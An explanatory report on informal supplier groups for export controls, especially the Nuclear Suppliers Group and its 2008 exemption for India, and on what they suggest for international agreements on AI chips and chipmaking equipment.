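# Informal supplier groups as a form of international AI agreement

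## What a supplier group is and why AI raises the question

A supplier group is a set of producer states that agree, without a treaty, to apply common rules to their exports of a sensitive technology. Western states formed an early one, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), in 1950 to restrict sales of arms and militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. It disbanded in 1994 (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*). Today's four main groups were formed between 1975 and 1996 and cover nuclear equipment, chemical and biological materials, missiles and conventional arms. Each member keeps its own export law and licensing office but promises the others to use them in the same way. That promise is politically binding, but nobody can enforce it under international law.

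Researchers on AI governance are interested in supplier groups because the processors used to train advanced AI systems come from a few firms in a few countries. If those countries agreed on whom to sell to and on what terms, they could in principle set conditions on the technology for everybody else. Success would depend on whether the suppliers kept to the agreement and whether other states accepted the terms or tried to escape them.

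### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a firm to get its government's permission before sending certain things abroad. Some of these are weapons, but the harder cases are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a pump that would work equally well in a fertiliser plant or a nerve-gas plant. In a June 2026 backgrounder, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to every destination and serve a general aim, such as keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, while a sanction applies to one state or buyer and aims to change its behaviour. The distinction has become less clear in recent years, and much of the dispute over chips is about it.

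Licensing officials start from a control list, which uses technical thresholds to define the items that need a licence. Brockmann explains that governments choose the thresholds to catch transfers that matter for weapons while leaving ordinary trade alone. Entries can be very detailed. One covers turboexpanders, which cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. According to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), its members lowered that entry's range of outlet temperatures in 2025 to match how the machines run, and added helium to it.

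A firm whose product meets a threshold applies for a licence. Officials then check who will receive the item and how the recipient intends to use it, and they grant or refuse the licence. This end-user check is the weak point of the procedure because it relies on documents that the buyer supplies, and buyers with something to hide falsify them.

No list can cover everything, so most systems add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or the government warns of one. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, describes two further tools in American law. The Entity List names companies and institutions that nobody may supply without a licence, and another rule restricts what American citizens and firms may do for certain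 foreign projects, even when no listed item is transferred. Until October 2022, American catch-all controls concerned weapons of mass destruction. That month the United States extended them to items for Chinese plants that make advanced chips.

Export controls do not stop a determined state for good, but Brockmann argues that they can expose a weapons programme, slow it down and make it more expensive, which gives other governments time to try persuasion or pressure. Licensing also lets a government see where sensitive goods are going, even when it approves every application.

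### Why one supplier is not enough

Suppose that only two states, A and B, have firms that make a certain furnace, and that a third state wants one for a weapons programme. A refuses to license the export. If B's firm has a furnace to spare, the buyer goes there instead, perhaps paying a little more and waiting a few months. The programme continues, and B's firm gains the sale that A's firm lost. Backfilling is the term for one supplier taking sales that another has given up because of an export control.

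B may do this even if it dislikes the weapons programme as much as A does. Suppose the sale would bring a profit of 10, each firm has an even chance of winning it if both governments allow it, and each government values keeping the furnace from the buyer at 8. The outcomes are then as follows.

| | B refuses | B allows the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
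| A allows the sale | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Whatever A does, B does better by selling. If A refuses, B gets 10 by selling instead of 8 by refusing, and if A sells, B gets 5 instead of 0. A can reason the same way, so both sell and get 5, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both refused.

If the value of denial rises from 8 to 12, B does better by refusing when it is confident that A will refuse, since 12 is more than 10. B still sells if it suspects that A will sell. Both governments now prefer that neither sells, and each lacks only assurance that the other will refuse. An informal group can solve this problem much more easily.

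American officials faced this problem in practice when they imposed export controls on chips in October 2022. One of them told Reuters afterwards that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, later said she had to be sure China could not simply buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe.

### What a group adds

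A supplier group tries to prevent backfilling with a few simple instruments. A shared control list requires A and B to license exports of the same furnace. Common guidelines set out the grounds on which their officials should refuse a licence. When a member refuses a particular export, it sends the others a denial notification, so B learns of A's refusal before the buyer arrives. In most of the groups, this notice triggers a no-undercut rule, under which other members promise to consult the member that refused before approving the same export.

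The rule is weaker than its name suggests, because B has promised only to consult and may still sell afterwards. If both governments care more about denying the buyer than about making the sale, the notice is almost enough on its own to prevent the sale, and the consultation is a formality. If they care more about the sale, only the embarrassment of overriding a partner restrains B. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, does not require even consultation. Its members must inform a partner whose refusal they have undercut, though they also report licences they have granted to non-members, which the other groups do not require.

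Members have not always followed these rules. Brockmann cites a 2002 report by the American government's audit office, which found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not share even basic information and that denial notices came late or never. Secure electronic systems have since fixed some of these problems, but members still share their most sensitive intelligence only with close allies.

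Four such groups operate today, and officials usually call them the multilateral export control regimes. When Brockmann counted their participants in December 2019, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 48, and it still reported 48 in May 2026.

| Group | Founded | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 48 |
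| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 |

The Missile Technology Control Regime works much like the others, with a common list, guidelines and notices of refusals. It requires its members to have a catch-all control for unlisted goods that may end up in a missile programme.

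### How a group differs from a treaty

Nuclear trade has both a treaty and a supplier group, which makes it the best place to compare them. The treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under Article III.2, parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is subject to safeguards (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Safeguards are a system of accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs.

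That is an obligation in international law, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary. Members apply them through their own legislation, as Tropepi (2026) told the treaty's review conference on behalf of the group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*. The difference is smaller for companies than for governments. Once a member has written the common list into its law, an exporter who ignores the list breaks that law, but the promise between states remains unenforceable.

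Membership rules differ more sharply. Any state may join the NPT, but a supplier group's existing members decide whom to admit, and any one of them can block an applicant. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three groups. SIPRI reports that those applications stalled because members still had concerns about its proliferation record, and that China then lost interest.

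Changes to the lists also require consensus, so any member can veto them. A treaty is hard to amend because each state has to ratify the new text, whereas a group can change an entry at its annual meeting without ratification. Even so, Brockmann puts the usual time for a change at two to four years, and Russia has used its veto to block new entries in the three groups it belongs to.

The treaty has much stronger verification than supplier groups do. IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons have not diverted their declared material. Supplier groups have no inspectors, so if a member quietly approves a sale that the guidelines forbid, its partners learn of it from their intelligence services or the press, if at all.

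Supplier groups differ most from treaties in what suppliers owe to buyers. Under the NPT, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and suppliers promise to cooperate with them. A buyer who thinks a supplier has broken that promise can raise it at a conference where both have a seat. A supplier group has made no promise to buyers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group aims not to hinder trade "unjustly", but its members judge what is unjust. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the resulting dispute, in which members present the group as providing a public good that makes peaceful trade possible, while developing states criticise it.

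A supplier group can still fill gaps in a treaty and clarify its terms. Tropepi points out that Article III.2 does not cover design information, such as reactor plans, or dual-use equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers both. The Zangger Committee, a smaller informal body, exists to decide which items count as specially designed under the article. No such treaty exists yet for AI, so a group of chip suppliers would start without the bargain that nuclear suppliers can cite.

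### Why AI chips invite the comparison

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Another plant packages the processor with stacks of fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand steps. At several of those steps, companies have almost no choice of supplier.

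Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

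| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

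ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Akimitsu adds that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI chips and that Taiwan has 92 percent of the most advanced chip manufacturing. The Taiwanese figure comes from a 2021 source and is best treated as approximate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

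*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies. The nuclear figure comes from a 2019 handbook on safeguards edited by James Doyle. It also appeared earlier in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which Belfield co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

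Akimitsu's data support the AI half of the comparison for some steps in chipmaking. One company makes EUV machines, and three make high-bandwidth memory. Other steps are less concentrated. The five largest makers of silicon wafers share 90 percent of their market, and some smaller firms also sell design software. But suppliers don't need to control every step, because a chipmaker can be stopped by the loss of any one that it can neither perform itself nor do without.

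But a supplier group has to bring together governments, so the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Belfield places the crucial firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A group of these five, the United States and four of its allies or partners, would be much smaller than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members.

The count also doesn't show how long a new supplier would take to enter the market. Belfield thought in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain able to replace the imports was years if not decades away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls the chain narrow, but adds that China has an emerging one of its own that already produces notable AI chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that refusing chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build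 its own supply chain. Supply is concentrated partly because of free trade, and a group that exploits this concentration may gradually reduce it.

Coordination is easier with few suppliers, but the nuclear record also shows that a group can survive with more of them, and with some in countries that don't belong to it. King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) counts manufacturers in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the group has continued to operate despite them.

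The comparison is weakest for AI models themselves. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations made 79 and American ones 68, so no group of American allies could represent the suppliers. Developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with moderate skill can then run the model without the huge computing power used to train it. Sastry and colleagues see no parallel to this in the nuclear field, where knowing how a weapon works has rarely been enough to build one.

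Chips are hard to track after they leave the factory, and *The Closing Window* (2026) judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. A lithography machine keeps producing chips for years after delivery, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. The case for a supplier group is therefore strongest for chipmaking machines, weaker for chips and very weak for models.

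### What it means for outside states to accept the rules

Suppliers with a monopoly can make outside states comply for a while, even if those states don't accept the rules as rightful. That acceptance, called legitimacy, has practical value for a group without courts or inspectors, because states will police their own companies if they think a rule is fair and look for ways around it if they don't. SIPRI argues that the four groups' controls have a claim to acceptance because they single out no country and rest on shared security aims, and that controls aimed at particular states put this acceptance at risk.

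Nobody can observe legitimacy directly, but the behaviour of outside states gives some evidence of it. The most favourable sign is that they copy the groups' lists. Tropepi says that many states have aligned their national controls with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. But states may have other reasons to do this. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have export controls since 2004, and a government that needs a list may simply take the one that exists.

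Applying to join is a more demanding step. India and Mexico were at first sceptical, fearing that the groups would keep advanced technology from them, but both later applied to and joined at least one. An applicant may believe in the rules or may want the access and veto that come with membership, and one usually cannot tell which from the application alone.

A government gives up little by stating its view in a United Nations vote, so the vote is better evidence of what it wants others to hear than of what it will do. It gives up more when it retaliates. China, which makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, began requiring export licenses for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Building substitutes is the slowest and most expensive response, and the hardest to reverse. It shows that a state no longer trusts the suppliers, although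 many states would want a chip industry anyway.

These signs depend more on the rule than on the government. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) praises the group's role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But China has responded to American restrictions on chips with its own restrictions on minerals.

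## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exemption for India

India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Stewart (2025) notes in *Finally a functional regime* that the reactor was not under safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. India had also not joined the NPT, so inspectors had no right to check where the plutonium went.

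### From Vienna to London

The Zangger Committee was already coordinating nuclear exports. Its fifteen states had begun meeting in Vienna in 1971 under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. They met because suppliers that interpreted the NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" differently would have competed on unequal terms. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. It published the list in September 1974, four months after the Indian test, according to the committee's history, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

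The committee's weakness was its link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). France, a major supplier, had refused to join the NPT and did not want to be associated with rules derived from it. An American official told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without mentioning the treaty.

Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, discussed a new forum with his planning staff that July. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and kept the group small to improve the chances of agreement. The seven countries began meeting secretly in London in 1975.

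Stewart uses British archives to show how much the French terms shaped the result. France would not accept any permanent institution, and its officials said they did not want a nuclear version of COCOM. Above all, it would not make sales conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Without them, a state could import one reactor under inspection and keep making plutonium in another, uninspected one.

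Britain counted four of the seven suppliers in favor of the full-scope condition and two more that would accept it if France did. British officials tried to get around French opposition with a "contamination" rule, which would have required inspections at any plant that handled inspected material. This failed, and the guidelines France accepted in November 1975 left out full-scope safeguards.

Under these guidelines, a buyer's government had to promise not to use its imports for any nuclear explosion, including one it described as peaceful. It had to protect nuclear material from theft, accept safeguards on what it imported and obtain the same promises from anyone it re-exported to. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. The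 buyer of an enrichment plant needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent. None of these rules applied to sales to the five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons.

The group had grown to fifteen governments by February 1978, when the IAEA published the group's guidelines on its behalf. Exporters had to know the rules to follow them, and press leaks had already made the group look like a cartel. In November 1975, members had discussed whether to bring in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision.

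### Why the group stopped meeting

The group's last full meeting of the 1970s was in September 1977. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted more meetings, but the United States had lost interest. President Carter's officials cared mainly about stopping reprocessing and moved that subject to a new international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards.

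France opposed further meetings for a different reason. Its diplomats argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on them, and that the group was unlikely to agree on anything that would make up for it. Outside states had no vote in the group, but the prospect of their anger helped keep the group from meeting for more than thirteen years.

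The gap in the guidelines mattered most in Pakistan's case. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Inverters are common in industry, but some high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The guidelines did not cover inverters, so Britain controlled its own exports of them and then asked other governments, one by one, to do the same. It began with five states it believed made inverters, then approached six more that might. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

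Stewart thinks a functioning group would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods, though his own evidence leaves some doubt. Britain avoided the group partly because it did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening to exploit the affair in Pakistan and partly because France preferred informal contacts, and regular meetings would not have solved either problem.

In 1981, Britain proposed common controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. British officials reasoned that the committee's authority came from states' commitments under the NPT, so developing countries would find it harder to attack as a club of nuclear haves. But the committee's mandate was limited to interpreting the treaty's phrase about specially designed equipment, which did not cover an inverter built for a lift or a textile mill, and the resulting controls were limited.

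### Iraq and the rules of 1992

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on its declared material, but it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, largely by importing dual-use items and building the specialised equipment itself. Neither the trigger list nor the inspections were designed to catch this.

The group met again in The Hague in March 1991. Stewart treats the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main cause, although Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use items, insisted that governments had known of the problem well before. The timing supports Thorne, because the meeting took place within days of the end of the Gulf War, before international inspectors had begun to uncover the programme. The inspectors' findings over the following year made agreement much easier.

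France had also changed its mind. It announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, and it told its partners that it could now accept full-scope safeguards. The United States and Germany already required them under their own policies. By the time the members met in Warsaw in April 1992, they had little to lose from the condition, since it would not disturb trade among themselves.

In Warsaw the members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also agreed a second set of guidelines, with a list of dual-use items, denial notifications and a no-undercut rule. A working group had drafted the dual-use rules in only four meetings. Iraq had shown that NPT membership might not be enough, and two years later the members added the Non-Proliferation Principle. Under this principle, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied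 that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even when the buyer belongs to the NPT and meets every other condition.

### One reactor sale under the guidelines

Suppose a firm in a member state wants to sell a power reactor to a country that has no nuclear weapons and belongs to the NPT. The reactor is on the trigger list, so the firm needs a licence from its own government. The group plays no part in the decision. It does not vote on sales or set quotas, and its members may compete for the contract.

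The licensing officials first check that the buyer has a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA. If it doesn't, the sale normally stops. The buyer's government then gives the seller's government formal written assurances about explosive use, physical protection and re-export, much as in the guidelines of the 1970s. It also promises not to pass on weapons-usable material or certain other sensitive items without the seller's consent. Since 2005 the officials have also had to consider whether the buyer has effective export controls.

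The officials then apply the Non-Proliferation Principle. They look at intelligence about the buyer, including any sign of secret procurement, and ask whether they are confident in the sale. They can refuse the sale at this step even if the buyer's paperwork is perfect.

The power station will also need dual-use items, such as certain valves and pumps, which the second set of guidelines covers. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, points out that these guidelines give officials criteria for judging risk rather than fixed conditions. The criteria include whether the item suits the declared purpose and whether the recipient has been involved in secret purchases before. If another member has already refused the sale, the no-undercut rule applies.

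If the buyer had also asked for an enrichment plant, it would have had to meet stricter conditions. One is having an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

If the buyer breaks its safeguards agreement once the reactor is running, the guidelines set out a procedure for each supplier to suspend further deliveries by national decision.

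The full-scope condition has two exceptions. A member may supply a state that lacks full-scope safeguards if the export is essential to the safety of an existing reactor, or if the supply agreement dates from before the rule. Russia used both to export fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007. Other members objected that the earlier agreement with India was only a general framework for cooperation, with no commitment to supply anything, and that Russia had offered too little evidence of a safety risk. They could not stop the deliveries, because each member interprets the exceptions for itself and the group has no body to settle disagreements.

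### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Suppliers base their conditions on Article III.2 of the NPT. Buyers point to Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. States without nuclear weapons regard this exchange as part of what they received for agreeing not to acquire them.

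The two articles are compatible for most sales. The 1992 rule goes beyond Article III.2, which requires safeguards only on the material connected with a particular export. But another paragraph of Article III already obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, so the supplier rule adds no requirement for parties that comply with the treaty. It most affected India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty.

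Buyers and suppliers disagree about what a supplier may refuse to sell to a treaty party that has kept its promises. Buyers argue that a country that has renounced nuclear weapons and opened its facilities to inspection has done what the treaty requires, and that a supplier that turns it away on suspicion is adding its own condition. Suppliers answer that Article IV is itself subject to the treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iraq passed its inspections. Both sides have a point, because the Non-Proliferation Principle and the restraint on enrichment and reprocessing allow refusals for which the treaty's text gives no explicit ground, but a rule without them would have let Iraq continue.

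Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, also complain about who made the rules, and this complaint has since reached the General Assembly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges it in its own account of itself, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which records the concern that suppliers have imposed requirements on states that took no part in writing them. According to this account, the members "understand the reasons for these concerns" but have always aimed to support peaceful cooperation.

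The treaty's review conferences, held about every five years, are a fairer guide to what outside states accepted than either side's summary. They show that the treaty's members had a say in the most important rule in the guidelines, which makes full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. A conference committee recommended this condition in 1990, two years before the suppliers adopted it. The 1995 conference endorsed it in a formal decision that also calls for buyers to make legally binding commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons.

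The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also set conditions for suppliers. In 1990, a conference committee asked the Zangger Committee to make sure that its requirements did not hamper peaceful programmes. In 2000, the full conference asked that any supplier arrangement be transparent and not hinder the development of nuclear energy by the treaty's parties, but it could not agree on a passage that named the Zangger Committee. The 2010 conference encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" in their own export controls. Suppliers cite this as an endorsement, although the conference named no group.

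The group has responded to the complaint about secrecy mainly by publishing more. The IAEA circulates its guidelines and lists, and the group held its first seminar for outsiders in 1997 and opened a website in 2002, but its meetings remain confidential. Reitmann reports that some members still resist further openness, and members cannot agree to share their data on refused exports even with the IAEA.

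Their answer on membership has more substance. The group has grown from seven governments to 48, and its members apply the same conditions to each other, which matters because most of them import nuclear goods. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil in the 1970s, but Brazil, Argentina and South Africa have all chaired the group since 2022. States outside the group can declare themselves adherents by writing to the IAEA, but this gives them no rights in the group.

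The group responds to the charge that export controls hold back development by saying that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Reitmann adds that in the European Union, export controls of all kinds applied to 2 percent of exports in 2022 and led to the refusal of 0.04 percent. These figures make a general blockade seem unlikely, but they leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, and projects that became too expensive during a long wait for a licence. Developing countries also object to the principle of the controls as much as to the amount of trade affected.

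### The exemption of 2008

India could not meet the full-scope condition without opening its weapons facilities to inspection, which it had no intention of doing. It was therefore largely shut out of the international market for reactors and fuel. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would change this. Their plan required the United States to amend its law, India to negotiate a safeguards agreement for its civilian facilities, and the suppliers to make an exception to their rule.

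American officials argued that India would never join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, so the rule no longer influenced its behavior. India had built its own bomb but had not spread the technology to others, unlike Pakistan, where the engineer A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold centrifuge technology abroad. The officials also argued that inspecting some Indian reactors was better than inspecting hardly any, and that nuclear power would help a fast-growing country burn less coal. Washington also wanted India as a partner in Asia, and American firms hoped for contracts. Because these last two reasons did not concern nuclear weapons, other governments had cause to wonder whether a less useful country would have received the same offer.

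The suppliers first considered the exemption in August 2008 but failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. None of them was a big nuclear exporter, but under the consensus rule any of them could have blocked the exemption. They wanted its terms to end trade if India tested another weapon, ban the supply of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India, and require regular reviews.

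A second meeting began on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement on the Civil Nuclear Initiative that restated India's commitment to disarmament. American leaders pressed the remaining holdouts, and China, which had expressed doubts late in the talks, did not use its veto. The members agreed to the exemption on 6 September. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) describes the agreement as reluctant, and the wording supports this.

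The final text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), reflects each of the holdouts' demands in weaker form. Any member that thinks circumstances require it can call for consultations, but no clause ends trade after an Indian test. After consulting, the members will act under a paragraph of the guidelines that covers, among other things, a buyer's explosion of a nuclear device. Enrichment and reprocessing exports stay under the existing rules on restraint. In place of a review, members notify each other of approved transfers at every annual meeting. The members adopted the text "without prejudice to national positions", so a government could allow it to pass and keep its own view of what a test would mean.

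The consensus rule often works this way in practice. A small state can hold out for better wording, but to block a decision altogether it has to face a great power's anger with few or no allies, and it loses allies as the talks go on. The holdouts asked for limits but got procedures instead. If India did conduct a nuclear test, the group would need consensus to cut off trade collectively, although each supplier could stop its own exports.

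The exemption rests on seven steps that India had taken or promised:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones in phases, and declaring the civilian ones to the IAEA;
- concluding a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities;
- signing an Additional Protocol for them;
- not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
- maintaining effective national export controls;
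- matching its control lists to the group's and following its guidelines;
- continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.

In return, members may sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use items for use in civilian facilities under safeguards.

| | Buyer without nuclear weapons, under the 1992 rule | India, under the 2008 exemption |
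|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | On all its nuclear activities | On facilities that India declares civilian |
| Legal promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | Expected, usually through the NPT | None |
| Nuclear tests | Forbidden by the NPT | Voluntary halt |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Restraint and extra conditions | The same |

Some of India's steps required little change, because it had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998 and had no wish to sell enrichment technology. The suppliers did gain from the inspections and the export controls. India, whose first test had led to the group's creation, could produce many of the items on the suppliers' lists and now agreed to control them as members do. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's isolation and of what he called "the technology denial regime".

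The Arms Control Association called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and denied that it brought India into the mainstream. Critics argued that India had little uranium of its own, so every tonne it could import for power stations would free a domestic tonne for weapons. Imports removed this constraint on weapons production, though they didn't oblige India to make more bombs. Reitmann also reports criticism that India's civilian and military facilities remain somewhat entangled, with material passing between them.

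The damage to the group's standing with outside states is easier to trace. States such as Egypt and Indonesia had permanently renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The suppliers waived both of the conditions endorsed in 1995 for India, a nuclear-armed state that had rejected the treaty, without seeking approval from the treaty's members. Until then, suppliers could answer the complaint that they had rewritten the treaty's bargain by pointing to the 1995 conference's approval, but that approval did not cover the exemption.

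### Pakistan and China's reactors

Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. Like India, it had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT, but its export record was far worse because of the Khan network. Members could cite that record to defend treating the two countries differently. But they had not written general criteria that distinguished the two, so Pakistan could describe the exemption as a favour to an American partner.

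Pakistan already had a supplier in China. When China joined the group in 2004, it claimed that an earlier agreement with Pakistan allowed it to keep supplying reactors despite the full-scope rule. Other members replied, as they had to Russia, that the document was not a supply agreement. China has since built more reactors for Pakistan at Chashma and Karachi.

The exemption cannot have caused this claim, which came four years earlier, but it did change the argument over later sales. Before 2008, a member that objected to a Chinese reactor sale could appeal to a rule that every member had promised to keep. Afterwards, China could point out that the United States had obtained an exception for its own partner. The United States, however, had asked for every member's consent and accepted conditions, while China relied on its own reading of an old contract. A government deciding whether to respect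 the group's rules might well conclude that China's method was quicker than seeking consent.

### India's bid for membership

The exemption gave India access to nuclear trade but no say in the group's rules. In 2011 the members tightened their guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing technology and made NPT membership one of the conditions for receiving it. The change applied to India because its exemption had left such exports under the general rules. Any member could have blocked the change, but India was not a member and had no vote.

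In 2010, the United States declared its support for Indian membership of all four supplier groups. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, according to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*. India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. The members discussed the matter in Seoul that June but have still not reached a decision.

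Unlike the three supplier groups that admitted India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group includes China and has rules closely tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejects. India's admission to the other groups therefore cannot show which of these differences matters more. China has led the opposition, but other members, including some that took part in the 2008 dispute, have also wanted to agree on general terms before considering any one applicant. If China withdrew its objection, India might still have to satisfy them.

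The group assesses applicants using a list of factors that members "should" consider, not a fixed test. The factors are whether the applicant can supply listed items, follows the guidelines, has legally based export controls, supports efforts against the spread of weapons, and belongs to and complies with the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty. India can make a good case on every factor except the treaty. Its supporters argue that members should weigh the factors together, so a strong record on the others can make up for being outside the treaty. Its opponents treat treaty membership as a minimum requirement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India and Pakistan were both refused because they do not belong to the NPT.

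China and Pakistan have argued for criteria that would apply to every applicant outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the 2008 exemption for India, publishing criteria in advance would let the group deny that it was choosing friends. A rejected state would also know why it had failed and what it could do about it. But such criteria are hard to write. If India could pass a test by promises alone, Pakistan could pass it by making the same promises. A test based on past exports would exclude Pakistan for things it cannot undo, and Pakistan would say that the members had drafted it for that purpose.

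In late 2016, Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who now heads the IAEA, circulated a draft that set out nine general commitments for applicants outside the NPT. It also suggested that any applicant admitted first should not block the next. Critics thought the commitments were so loose that India could claim to have met them already. The draft did not lead to agreement.

Supporters of case-by-case admission reply that the group exists to judge risk, and that a state's conduct is the best evidence of it. India produces goods on the group's lists, so its membership would bring an important supplier into the exchange of intelligence and export refusals. Opponents, as Reitmann reports, argue that the group would gain little because India already follows the guidelines, and that a forty-ninth member with a veto would make agreement harder. They also argue that admitting a nuclear-armed state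 that never joined the NPT would contradict the group's principles. The order of admission is also a problem, because if India were admitted before Pakistan, it could veto Pakistan's entry for as long as it wished.

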